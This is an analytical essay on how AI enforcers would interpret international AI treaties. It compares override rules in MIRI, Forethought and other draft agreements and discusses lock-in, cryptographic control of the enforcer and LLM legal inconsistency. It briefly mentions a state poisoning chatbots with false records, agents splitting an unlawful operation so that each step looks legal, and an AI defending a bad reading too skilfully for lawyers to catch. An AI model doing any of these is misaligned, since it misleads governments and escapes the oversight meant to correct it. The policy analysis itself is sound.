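Agents could interpret the agreement using the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention. Under these rules, an interpreter considers the treaty's words and purpose, related agreements, the members' later practice and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear, or the result would be absurd, the interpreter can turn to the negotiating records. Members could try to correct a reading through a subsequent agreement, but the agents would have to learn about it, either through retraining or by consulting an up-to-date database.

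Some of the evidence may be missing or false. Many negotiating records are scattered or closed to the public. A government could also publish false accounts of how states apply the treaty, hoping that AI systems will absorb them. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has apparently tried this with political news, publishing as many as 10,000 articles a day. Later tests found leading chatbots repeating its false claims at least 33% of the time. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests letting agents consult only authenticated records.

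The article also suggests that a treaty could tell agents to look mainly at how other treaty-following agents have applied it. Each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, which would create a record too large for a few forged documents to distort. But the agents' past readings would become evidence for their future ones, and a mistake many of them shared would look like settled practice. The article acknowledges that treating agents' decisions as evidence of what their governments believe the law to be would be controversial.

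The other option is a treaty with its own rules of interpretation and a special human tribunal. The tribunal could rule on incidents after they happened, or decide hypothetical cases in advance to guide the agents. Over time the agents could extrapolate from its case law. The article favours leaving the final say to independent human experts, partly because an agent reasoning alone might reach conclusions that no lawyer would accept. A tribunal could also change its mind, so the agents would not be stuck with one reading of an old text.

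*Treaty-Following AI* says that the tribunal might drift from what members want, and that members might then leave and write a new treaty. It does not give them a vote to overturn the tribunal's rulings, and it lists withdrawal as a question for later work. Its stated aim is to describe a mechanism that could suit many treaties, without recommending the best institutions for any one of them.

### When agents disagree

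Two governments' agents may read the same clause differently. A government's lawyer usually looks for a defensible reading that suits the client, rather than the best reading a neutral judge would look for, and governments may want their agents to do the same. Until a tribunal rules, each side's agents would follow their own reading. According to the article, members might tolerate small differences of this kind. They would probably be less tolerant if one side's agents kept finding that the treaty allowed what the other side's agents had refused to do.

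A similar problem arises when a team of agents divides an unlawful operation into small steps. Each agent may conclude that its own step is legal and that any breach is in the others' steps.

It may also be hard to find out why an agent chose an interpretation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models to identify rules of customary international law. The models described the correct method, but further questions showed that they had not used it. Members could test agents on many cases until everyone accepted the answers, regardless of the reasoning. That might be enough for familiar cases, but members most need an adjudicator for the cases nobody thought to test.

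The article called the agents of its time too brittle for the scheme. Much of the evidence for that judgement dates from 2025 or earlier, and some was already encouraging. In the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, anonymous AI-written briefs earned average to superior scores, though the judges found their substantive analysis weak.

### MIRI's multilateral draft

The most detailed voting rules are in draft AI treaties by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of artificial superintelligence until it can be done safely. People would interpret and enforce these treaties, but the drafts are relevant to AI-enforced agreements because they separate details that officials can change quickly from terms that only an amendment can change.

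One version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. A new international agency would run the treaty under an Executive Council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the other ten members would serve two-year terms.

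The agency's staff could propose new definitions and methods, including new limits on training and a list of restricted research. A majority of the Council would have to approve them. That would take eight votes if all 15 members voted, but the Council can meet with only ten members present, so six votes could be enough.

In an emergency, the agency's Director-General could change the training limits, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research without waiting for a vote. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the Council approved it. This resembles the confirmation rule in the voting model. Article III does not specify whether the Director-General could issue the same change again after it lapsed.

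Changes to the purposes of the articles or to the voting rules need an amendment. At least a third of the parties must support considering it, and then every party must accept it. But if the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. If 180 of 190 governments accept an amendment and the other ten never reply, it fails under the ordinary procedure but passes if the Council has recommended it.

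The annotations explain that a high threshold protects the treaty both from short-term pressure to weaken it and from governments that want needless restrictions. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, though they also say that amending that treaty takes a majority of its parties, far short of unanimity. MIRI wants technical details to be easier to change because AI develops quickly. The annotations also note that experts may not trust governments to settle technical questions or adapt fast enough.

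MIRI's draft does not say who decides whether a change is technical or fundamental. Suppose the Council votes eight to seven to add most research on computer chips to the restricted list. The majority could call this a new definition, while the minority could argue that it changes the purpose of the article and so needs everyone's consent. WTO members can have the same argument about whether an interpretation is really an amendment. The draft provides no court to settle such disputes. A government with a complaint must first raise it with the other state, which has five days to explain itself. The government can then ask the Council to adjudicate, so the same majority that adopted the definition could rule that it had the power to do so.

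Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a state can leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After it leaves, other states may still use sanctions, cyber operations or military force to stop it from building superintelligence. MIRI made leaving difficult because one country's departure could restart a race. These conditions also mean that a government outvoted on an interpretation could not credibly threaten to leave.

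### The version led by the United States and China

In November 2025 MIRI published a version with far fewer vetoes, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It gives control to an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary*, those two may "perhaps ultimately" be its only members.

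The two governments can amend the treaty whenever they agree. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. A technical body updates definitions, and either government can veto its decisions. Emergency changes last 30 days and need both governments' approval to continue. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be more flexible if fewer states have to consent to changes, and that its rules should reflect the two countries' dominance in AI.

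Giving only the United States and China a vote on amendments would remove most of the obstacles that Scharpf described, but just for those two states. All the others would have to accept the amendments or give up their AI hardware and leave. The United States or China could also still be stuck with a rule it wanted to change, because the other could refuse.

Disputes between the United States and China would be especially hard to settle. The Council decides by consensus, and the draft treaty makes no exception for a member accused of a violation. If the United States accused China, China could block a finding against itself, as a losing party could under GATT. The draft allows a state with credible evidence to take protective action without the Council's approval, as a last resort. A deadlock over what the treaty means could therefore end in sanctions, sabotage or an attack.

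### Forethought's voting weights

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes a different approach, in which a group of countries would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. The plan defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought, a research organisation, modelled the project on Intelsat, which began as an international organisation for satellite communications.

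Votes would depend on shares. The United States would have 52%, and the eight other founding countries would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules, whether or not they joined. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy shares, but without votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include amending the treaty, enforcing it and setting limits on the AI's "model spec", the document that describes how the AI should behave. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to consent to major decisions, but the draft treaty in its appendix leaves this out.

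That omission could determine whether the United States can amend the treaty alone. If all shares count, it needs almost 15 more percentage points for a major decision, and the other founders could supply them only by voting together. But the last 23% will be unsold when the project begins. If unsold shares do not count, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and can amend the treaty alone. The same would happen later if companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares. The founders' vote would prevent the United States from acting alone in either case. No override could pass without American consent under any method of counting.

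Forethought gives the United States a majority because it doubts that Washington would join otherwise, and because decisions would be faster. The higher threshold is meant to limit American power over the most important questions. As physical safeguards, decrypting the AI models would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The plan does not say whether one country could use the switches alone. If one country could, a founder that lost a vote could stop the project, much as the United States stopped the Appellate Body.

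The plan says little about interpretation. An expert committee could decide whether AGI had arrived, and permanent arrangements are due within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But the plan gives no one the general task of deciding what the treaty or the model spec means. Members might disagree, for example, about whether an AI that usually defers to American law meets the requirement that it not be loyal to any single country. They could vote to rewrite the spec, but until they did, the AI would act on its own understanding of it.

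The draft has no withdrawal clause. Finke points out that under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks such a clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

### An agreement that expires

MIRI's treaties have no end date, so their terms stay in force if members cannot agree on new ones. Finke instead recommends that an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI end after five years. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

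Expiry would also end any interpretation of the agreement, so a government that benefited from a disputed reading could not preserve it just by refusing to negotiate. But expiry would help a government that wanted no limits at all, since it could refuse an extension. Finke notes that if unanimity seemed too unlikely, the agreement could let a smaller group of members approve the next phase.

States could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose that period because the fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. A shorter notice period would help members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

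### The clauses compared

The table covers the plans that set out an agreement in some detail. People interpret the agreement in all of them except *Treaty-Following AI*, although Forethought's AI would also have to apply its model spec.

| Plan | Who interprets the agreement | What it takes to correct a reading | What applies meanwhile | Can a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Treaty-Following AI*, ordinary treaty rules | Each government's AI agents | No vote set; members can agree on a meaning | Each agent's own reading | Left open |
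| *Treaty-Following AI*, with a tribunal | AI agents, guided by a human tribunal | A new ruling; no vote set for overturning the tribunal | The tribunal's last ruling or, if there is none, each agent's own reading | Left open |
| MIRI, multilateral draft | The Executive Council, by majority | Definitions: a Council majority. Main text: every party, or no objection within 90 days if the Council recommends the change | Existing terms; emergency changes last 30 days | Yes, with 12 months' notice and the loss of its AI hardware |
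| MIRI, US–China draft | The Executive Council, by consensus | Both governments to amend; either can veto a technical decision | Existing terms; emergency changes last 30 days | Same as above |
| Forethought | Nobody named, except a committee on whether AGI has arrived | Two-thirds of votes to amend; the main proposal adds two-thirds of founders | Existing terms | No clause |
| Finke | A new organisation judges whether members have met the conditions for relaxing limits | No vote set | Existing limits, until the agreement expires | Yes, with four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

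MIRI's drafts have the most complete override rules, but they give AI no say over what the treaty means. *Treaty-Following AI* gives AI the most say but specifies no override vote. This is partly because researchers have tended to start with what an agreement should restrict or how to verify it. Finke makes this point about the rules for relaxing or ending an agreement, which have received little attention.

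*Treaty-Following AI* mentions the Appellate Body as a warning about poor treaty design. The tribunal the article proposes could also gain more control over the treaty's meaning than the members intended, and AI agents could apply each of its rulings thousands of times before the members agreed on a response.

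## How override rules would decide whether an AI enforcer's interpretations last

No government has yet had to overturn an AI's reading of a treaty. A hypothetical case can show what each override rule would do, and the records of the EU and the WTO suggest what would change if the adjudicator were an AI.

Five states, A to E, agree not to carry out any training run of more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. They assign an AI system to monitor their data centres and stop any run that exceeds the limit. When they sign, all five are thinking of new models built from scratch. A laboratory in C then fine-tunes an old model, training it further on a smaller set of data to improve it at some task. The AI decides that fine-tuning belongs to the same "training run" as the original work, adds the two totals and stops the laboratory.

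States A and B have few large models and welcome anything that slows their rivals. C, D and E had planned to keep improving their own models. Suppose the reading benefits A by 2 a year and B by 4, but harms C, D and E by 5 each. The five states together then have a net loss of 9 a year.

### The reading under four rules

If a simple majority can override the AI, C, D and E have the three votes they need. A and B gain 6 between them, so they could offer E slightly more than 5 for its vote. But C and D stand to lose 10 and can outbid them.

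A four-fifths rule requires one more vote, from either A or B. A would lose 2 by agreeing, so a payment of slightly more than 2 should be enough to buy its vote. The price could fall below that, because A and B each have to worry that the other will sell first, leaving them without the reading or a payment.

Under unanimity, the objectors need both A and B to agree. They must pay the two more than 6 in total, and each can hold out for a large share of the 9 that the five would gain from a deal.

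The fourth rule reverses the default, so the reading lapses after two years unless all five states renew it. C can therefore end it alone by refusing to renew. The agreement must also specify what the AI applies afterwards, because if the members merely delete the old ruling and put the same question to the same model, they will probably get the same answer. If the AI had instead decided that fine-tuning never counts, A could have ended that reading in the same way, so no contested reading would last more than two years.

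| Rule | Result if nobody pays for votes | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (3 of 5) | The reading falls | One objector changes sides |
| Four-fifths (4 of 5) | The reading stands | A or B changes sides |
| Unanimity | The reading stands | A and B both change sides |
| Lapse unless all five renew | The reading falls after two years | C, D and E all agree to renew it |

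A and B may also stop benefiting from the reading. Suppose each has a 10% chance of doing so every year, independently of the other, and no other state starts to benefit. Without payments, the reading would eventually be overridden under either rule, after about five years on average under the four-fifths rule and almost 15 under unanimity.

### A second lock on the AI itself

Judges can read a new law that overturns their ruling, but an AI that relies only on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, will keep applying the old reading until somebody changes the weights or the instructions. Members have good reason to make such changes difficult, since a state that could secretly edit the AI could exempt itself from the agreement. The five members might therefore each hold a cryptographic key and require all five keys for any change.

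This undoes the simple majority rule. If C, D and E win the vote on fine-tuning but A withholds its key, the AI goes on stopping their laboratories. The real threshold is therefore the five states needed to carry out the decision, not the three needed to win the vote.

The states could avoid this by keeping their agreed interpretations in a separate file that the AI must consult before each decision. Three of the five states could then change the file, though changing the model would still require all five. But the AI has to interpret the file too. If its instructions require it to ignore any amendment that lacks unanimous consent, it must decide whether the vote on fine-tuning interpreted the treaty or amended it. It would then be judging an attempt to overrule itself, as the EU's court does when legislators respond to its treaty rulings.

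In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought expects that the governing board of a project to build AGI would have the final say wherever the AI's constitution was unclear. The board could settle whether an override vote was valid, but the outcome would then depend on the board's own voting rule.

### What automatic enforcement could remove

Many contested rulings in the EU and the WTO lost some of their force without an override. Governments complied late or narrowly, the United States let the Appellate Body's seats go empty, and the UK left the EU. An AI enforcer could prevent each of these responses, depending on how members build it, but this is an inference from how such systems might work.

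A state would find it harder not to comply with a ruling if its own AI agents refused to carry out forbidden orders. Most EU countries could put off full compliance with the ruling on doctors' on-call hours because people ran the hospitals and set the rotas. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that agents could follow even a non-binding political statement as if it were hard law. Governments could therefore bind themselves in practice with a text that has no amendment procedure because nobody thought it needed one.

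Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses stronger devices, such as systems that would damage a state's own assets if it broke a deal. It also imagines the United States and China building a joint AI-controlled military force powerful enough to deter either from defecting. If that force treated withdrawal as a breach, a state that disliked the AI's interpretation of the agreement could not escape it by leaving.

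An AI has no term of office, so a government could not block it by refusing to fill a seat, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. The government would have to withhold something else that needed regular consent, such as money for electricity or permission to install security updates. If nobody updated the model, no retirement would change its interpretations. A landslide election would not necessarily change them either, though one may have influenced the US Supreme Court's reversal in 1937.

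Governments could still get around the enforcer by giving forbidden work to people, using AI systems outside the agreement or hiding a data centre. Members could also keep the right to switch the enforcer off.

### The case that AI could preserve a goal for millions of years

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for at least millions of years. They discuss only briefly how likely people are to try this.

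The argument starts from the claim that a stored AI mind could answer new questions about what its makers wanted. Writing preserves only a little of what people thought, so nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology invented since. Copying protects the stored mind from accidental damage. If each stored digit has a one in 1,000 chance of corruption, keeping three copies and using the majority value reduces the chance of an error in that digit to about three in a million, and keeping five reduces it to about one in 100 million. Storing the copies in different places protects them from local disasters.

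An institution also needs agents that stay loyal to its goal. Past regimes changed when leaders died or soldiers refused to defend them. AI systems don't have to die, and Finnveden and colleagues think developers could probably align them with a chosen goal, given enough time and effort. Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it began with most of the world's economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from emerging.

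The argument is weakest on drift. An enforcer must learn about a changing world to do its job, and what it learns might alter its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an unchanged copy of the original AI and starting it afresh for each hard question. Several such copies could review the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. If they still disagreed, a cautious institution could pick a poor but not disastrous option and keep its AI systems away from that question in future. In the extreme, it could halt technological progress so that no new questions arose.

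In the five-state case, this procedure would preserve the disputed reading. Every fresh copy would probably count fine-tuning, because the original did. The procedure guards against later drift, but it cannot correct an initial misreading. *AGI and Lock-in* considers such errors tolerable in an AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction, as long as it stops every flagrant use and rarely interferes with normal activity. For C, D and E, however, the dispute is entirely about a borderline case.

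A stable institution can still allow correction. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that would resist every source of change except a few that their founders had approved, such as democratic votes. If members built an AI enforcer this way, the override threshold would matter more than it does in the EU or the WTO, because an override would be the only remaining way to change an interpretation.

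How long a reading lasts also depends on the members. If governments gave their votes to AI systems with fixed instructions, A and B might each have only a 1% chance a year of changing position. The fine-tuning reading would then last about 150 years on average under unanimity, instead of almost 15. Even so, the argument for millions of years applies only to an institution that nobody can overpower, which rules out a five-state agreement that outsiders could disable by force.

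### Whether AI systems give consistent readings

An interpretation can last only if the AI keeps giving it, and early tests suggested that language models were inconsistent. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put each of 500 hard questions from real cases repeatedly to leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. Even with the models set to be as predictable as possible, their answers to the same question, word for word, sometimes favored one party and sometimes the other.

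Models were even less consistent when the wording of a question changed. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 disputes about insurance cover and asked about each in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the model disagreed with a statement. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer to all nine versions, so a government that controlled the wording could often have got the result it wanted.

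Most of those models were small or had received little training beyond the first stage, so they are a poor guide to a future enforcer. Purushothama and colleagues report a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in wording when it reasoned before answering, but that its answers still did not track those of ordinary people well.

The same experiment shows how much a model's answers can change between versions. When asked the plainest form of the question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered that the policy covered the loss in 80 of the 138 disputes. After its developers trained it to follow instructions, it gave that answer in none. For a larger Llama model, the count rose from 28 to 59. Replacing the five states' enforcer could therefore change the interpretation of "training run", but it might also change the interpretation of many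 other clauses.

More recent models agree with one another much more often. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reports a test on 119 recent commercial contracts, each with one clause hidden. Six models were given a dispute that the clause would settle and asked to choose its likely content from four options. They were right 87% of the time, and all six were right on 87 of the 119 contracts. In a smaller test on three contracts, the models scored 88%, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers and 55% for members of the public.

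All six models failed on the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. In each of the five, the hidden clause reversed the usual commercial or legal rule. Across the whole set, the models recovered about 94% of conventional clauses but only 60% of unconventional ones. An AI classified the clauses as conventional or unconventional, however, and experts might have classified some differently.

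The result comes from contracts rather than treaties, but it suggests that replacing the AI may not always correct a misreading. If technical writers usually count fine-tuning as training, models from several companies may all do the same, even if the five states meant something else. The models did worst on unusual clauses, and a clause can be unusual because the members bargained hard over it.

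Consistency is also less valuable when a clause has no single meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that there is one correct answer. If governments chose a word because it was vague, an AI that always interprets it the same way will give one of them the meaning that government could not get in the negotiations.

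An AI enforcer's early interpretation may also reinforce itself. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. The human judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant factors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. If the enforcer treats its own past decisions as precedent, its first ruling on fine-tuning could shape all the later ones, and even a replacement enforcer might follow those rulings. This is an inference from one older model and one invented case.

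### How AI could make readings easier to correct

The same technology could make overrides easier to agree on. AI systems could do the Commission's job of working out what each government would accept, so the members would rely less on one official proposer.

Suppose an AI looking for a compromise on fine-tuning suggests counting it only when it uses more than a tenth of the original model's training operations. A's gain from the reading falls from 2 to 1.5 and B's from 4 to 3, while C, D and E lose only 1 each. The three objectors save 12 a year and need to pay A and B only 1.5 to leave them no worse off. Abolishing the reading would have saved the objectors 15 but required them to pay 6. The compromise leaves 10.5 to share instead of 9, and diplomats working alone might not have found it.

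But the AI cannot make A accept. Under unanimity A could still hold out for more, and its own AI might advise it to.

AI could do more good before the agreement takes effect. The five states could test the proposed enforcer on thousands of invented cases and look for answers that surprised any of them or differed between models. Fine-tuning would probably come up in these tests. C could then keep the reading out by refusing to sign, without needing any other state's vote. Different models giving the same reading would not prove it safe, though, because models shared errors in Arbel and Hoffman's test.

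*Treaty-Following AI* suggests using the results to write much longer treaties. Because AI agents can search long documents quickly, the text could cover individual data centres, close likely loopholes and include rules that apply only if a particular technology appears. The article also warns that governments may have too little time or too few diplomats to negotiate such detail, and that a longer text has more places where one clause can contradict another. It adds that some governments may be able to agree only on general ideas, and that testing would expose disagreements that vague wording had let them ignore.

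### Comparing the remedies

Members could also design the agreement to make interpretations easier to correct. Each remedy would help C, D and E in the fine-tuning dispute but would also have drawbacks.

| Remedy | Effect on the fine-tuning reading | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A lower threshold for readings than for aims | Three or four states can reverse it | A majority rewrites the bargain and calls it interpretation |
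| Expiry of the reading | It ends unless members renew it | Settled questions keep reopening |
| Expiry of the whole agreement | It ends with the agreement | The strongest state dictates the new terms |
| Human confirmation | It needs approval from a human tribunal | Delay, or approval without real scrutiny |
| Suspension by a minority | Two states can pause it | States that break the rules suspend their enforcement |
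| Exit | It stops binding a state that leaves | The race to train larger models resumes |

A low threshold would put A at risk if it had closed several data centres in return for the limit on training. C, D and E could vote that a "training run" means only work completed within a month, and then train enormous models over longer periods. The limit would remain in the text, but A would have got almost nothing in return for closing its data centres. American negotiators had a similar fear when they helped make the WTO's interpretation power so hard to use. Under a four-fifths rule, A and B together could block such a vote, but only unanimity would let A block it alone.

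The treaty could instead let a majority cancel the AI's readings but not write its own. It might state that any activity it does not name is allowed. Three states could then restore that rule for fine-tuning, while exempting slow training would take all five. This would protect A's bargain better but also favour whoever next invents a way of improving models that the treaty does not name.

A threshold's effect can also change over time. *AGI and World Government* recommends fixing each country's share of the votes, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating large numbers of digital citizens. It acknowledges that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate. A two-thirds rule that once required broad support might later let a small part of the world's population decide.

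Letting the whole agreement expire is riskier than letting one interpretation expire. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, and Forethought thinks this may have made it possible for governments to sign. But Forethought also warns that if one side has become much stronger by the time an agreement ends, the new terms will reflect that. Both sides may start competing for a strong position well before the end date, and the agreement could collapse early. A two-year limit on the fine-tuning interpretation would risk much less, since the main limit on training would remain.

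If a human tribunal must confirm the AI's interpretations, the members must decide what happens while it deliberates. If the AI blocks fine-tuning in the meantime, A and B gain from every delay. If it allows fine-tuning, C may finish and copy an improved model before the tribunal rules against it. *Treaty-Following AI* also warns that a highly capable AI might justify a bad reading so skilfully that human lawyers could not find the flaw. The choice of lawyers matters too, because specialists in different branches of international law may favour different rules.

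Suspension by a minority works fastest. A rule might let any two states pause an interpretation for 90 days and send it to a tribunal. C and D could then protect their laboratories without waiting for a vote, but two states secretly breaking the limit could also pause the interpretation that would expose them. Allowing only one suspension of each interpretation would prevent states from blocking it permanently.

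Exit gives each state some protection whatever the others want, but the protection is unequal. The others might change the reading to keep a state with the largest data centres, but let a small state leave. If C left, D and E would still be bound by the reading, with one fewer vote against it.

Forethought considers another safeguard, mainly for deals between individuals. The parties could agree in advance that a future AI model may void their deal if it finds that they misjudged the terms when they made it. The model would have to distinguish a real mistake from regret about the outcome. In a comment on Forethought and finm's (2026) summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked why parties who trust later and wiser actors to cancel a deal shouldn't agree only on general principles and let those actors work out the terms. That would avoid locking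 early mistakes into the text, but it would give the interpreter even more power and make the rule for overriding it more important.

### Why some agreements may need to be hard to undo

Making interpretations easy to correct is not always an advantage. Forethought argues that some valuable deals are possible only while the parties do not know who will come out ahead, and that these deals must be binding to be worth making.

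In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a large enough lead in AI to take almost everything. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner would have 10,000 and the loser 1. Under a binding deal, each would have 5,000.

The example assumes that each country values resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The even gamble between 1 and 10,000 is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 1 times 10,000. The deal gives each country 50 times that. Both countries still prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. A country that knows it will win has no reason to offer the other anything.

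Expiry dates and easy exit would destroy much of this benefit, because the winner could wait for the deal to end or leave it. The loser's half is secure here because the loser can veto changes. Forethought is more hopeful than not that AI could make such a deal enforceable, but it also worries that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. For private deals, it suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%. It also suggests that early deals settle only who owns resources, leaving open how the owners may use them.

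This case for binding deals supports a high threshold for changing terms that the parties knowingly accepted. It does much less to justify protecting an AI's later reading of those terms, but the terms and the reading are hard to separate in practice. If an AI decided that "resources" included computers but excluded the energy to run them, an equal split could become very unequal without any amendment. The losing side would need a way to challenge that reading, but the other side could call any challenge an attempt to reopen the deal.

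The parties could reduce this conflict by deciding in advance who rules on such disputes and what applies until they do. For example, they could require both governments' consent to change the equal split, but let either government send a disputed interpretation to an independent human tribunal and freeze the affected resources until the tribunal decided. Neither side could then gain by delaying, though both would have to trust the tribunal and the AI would have to obey it.
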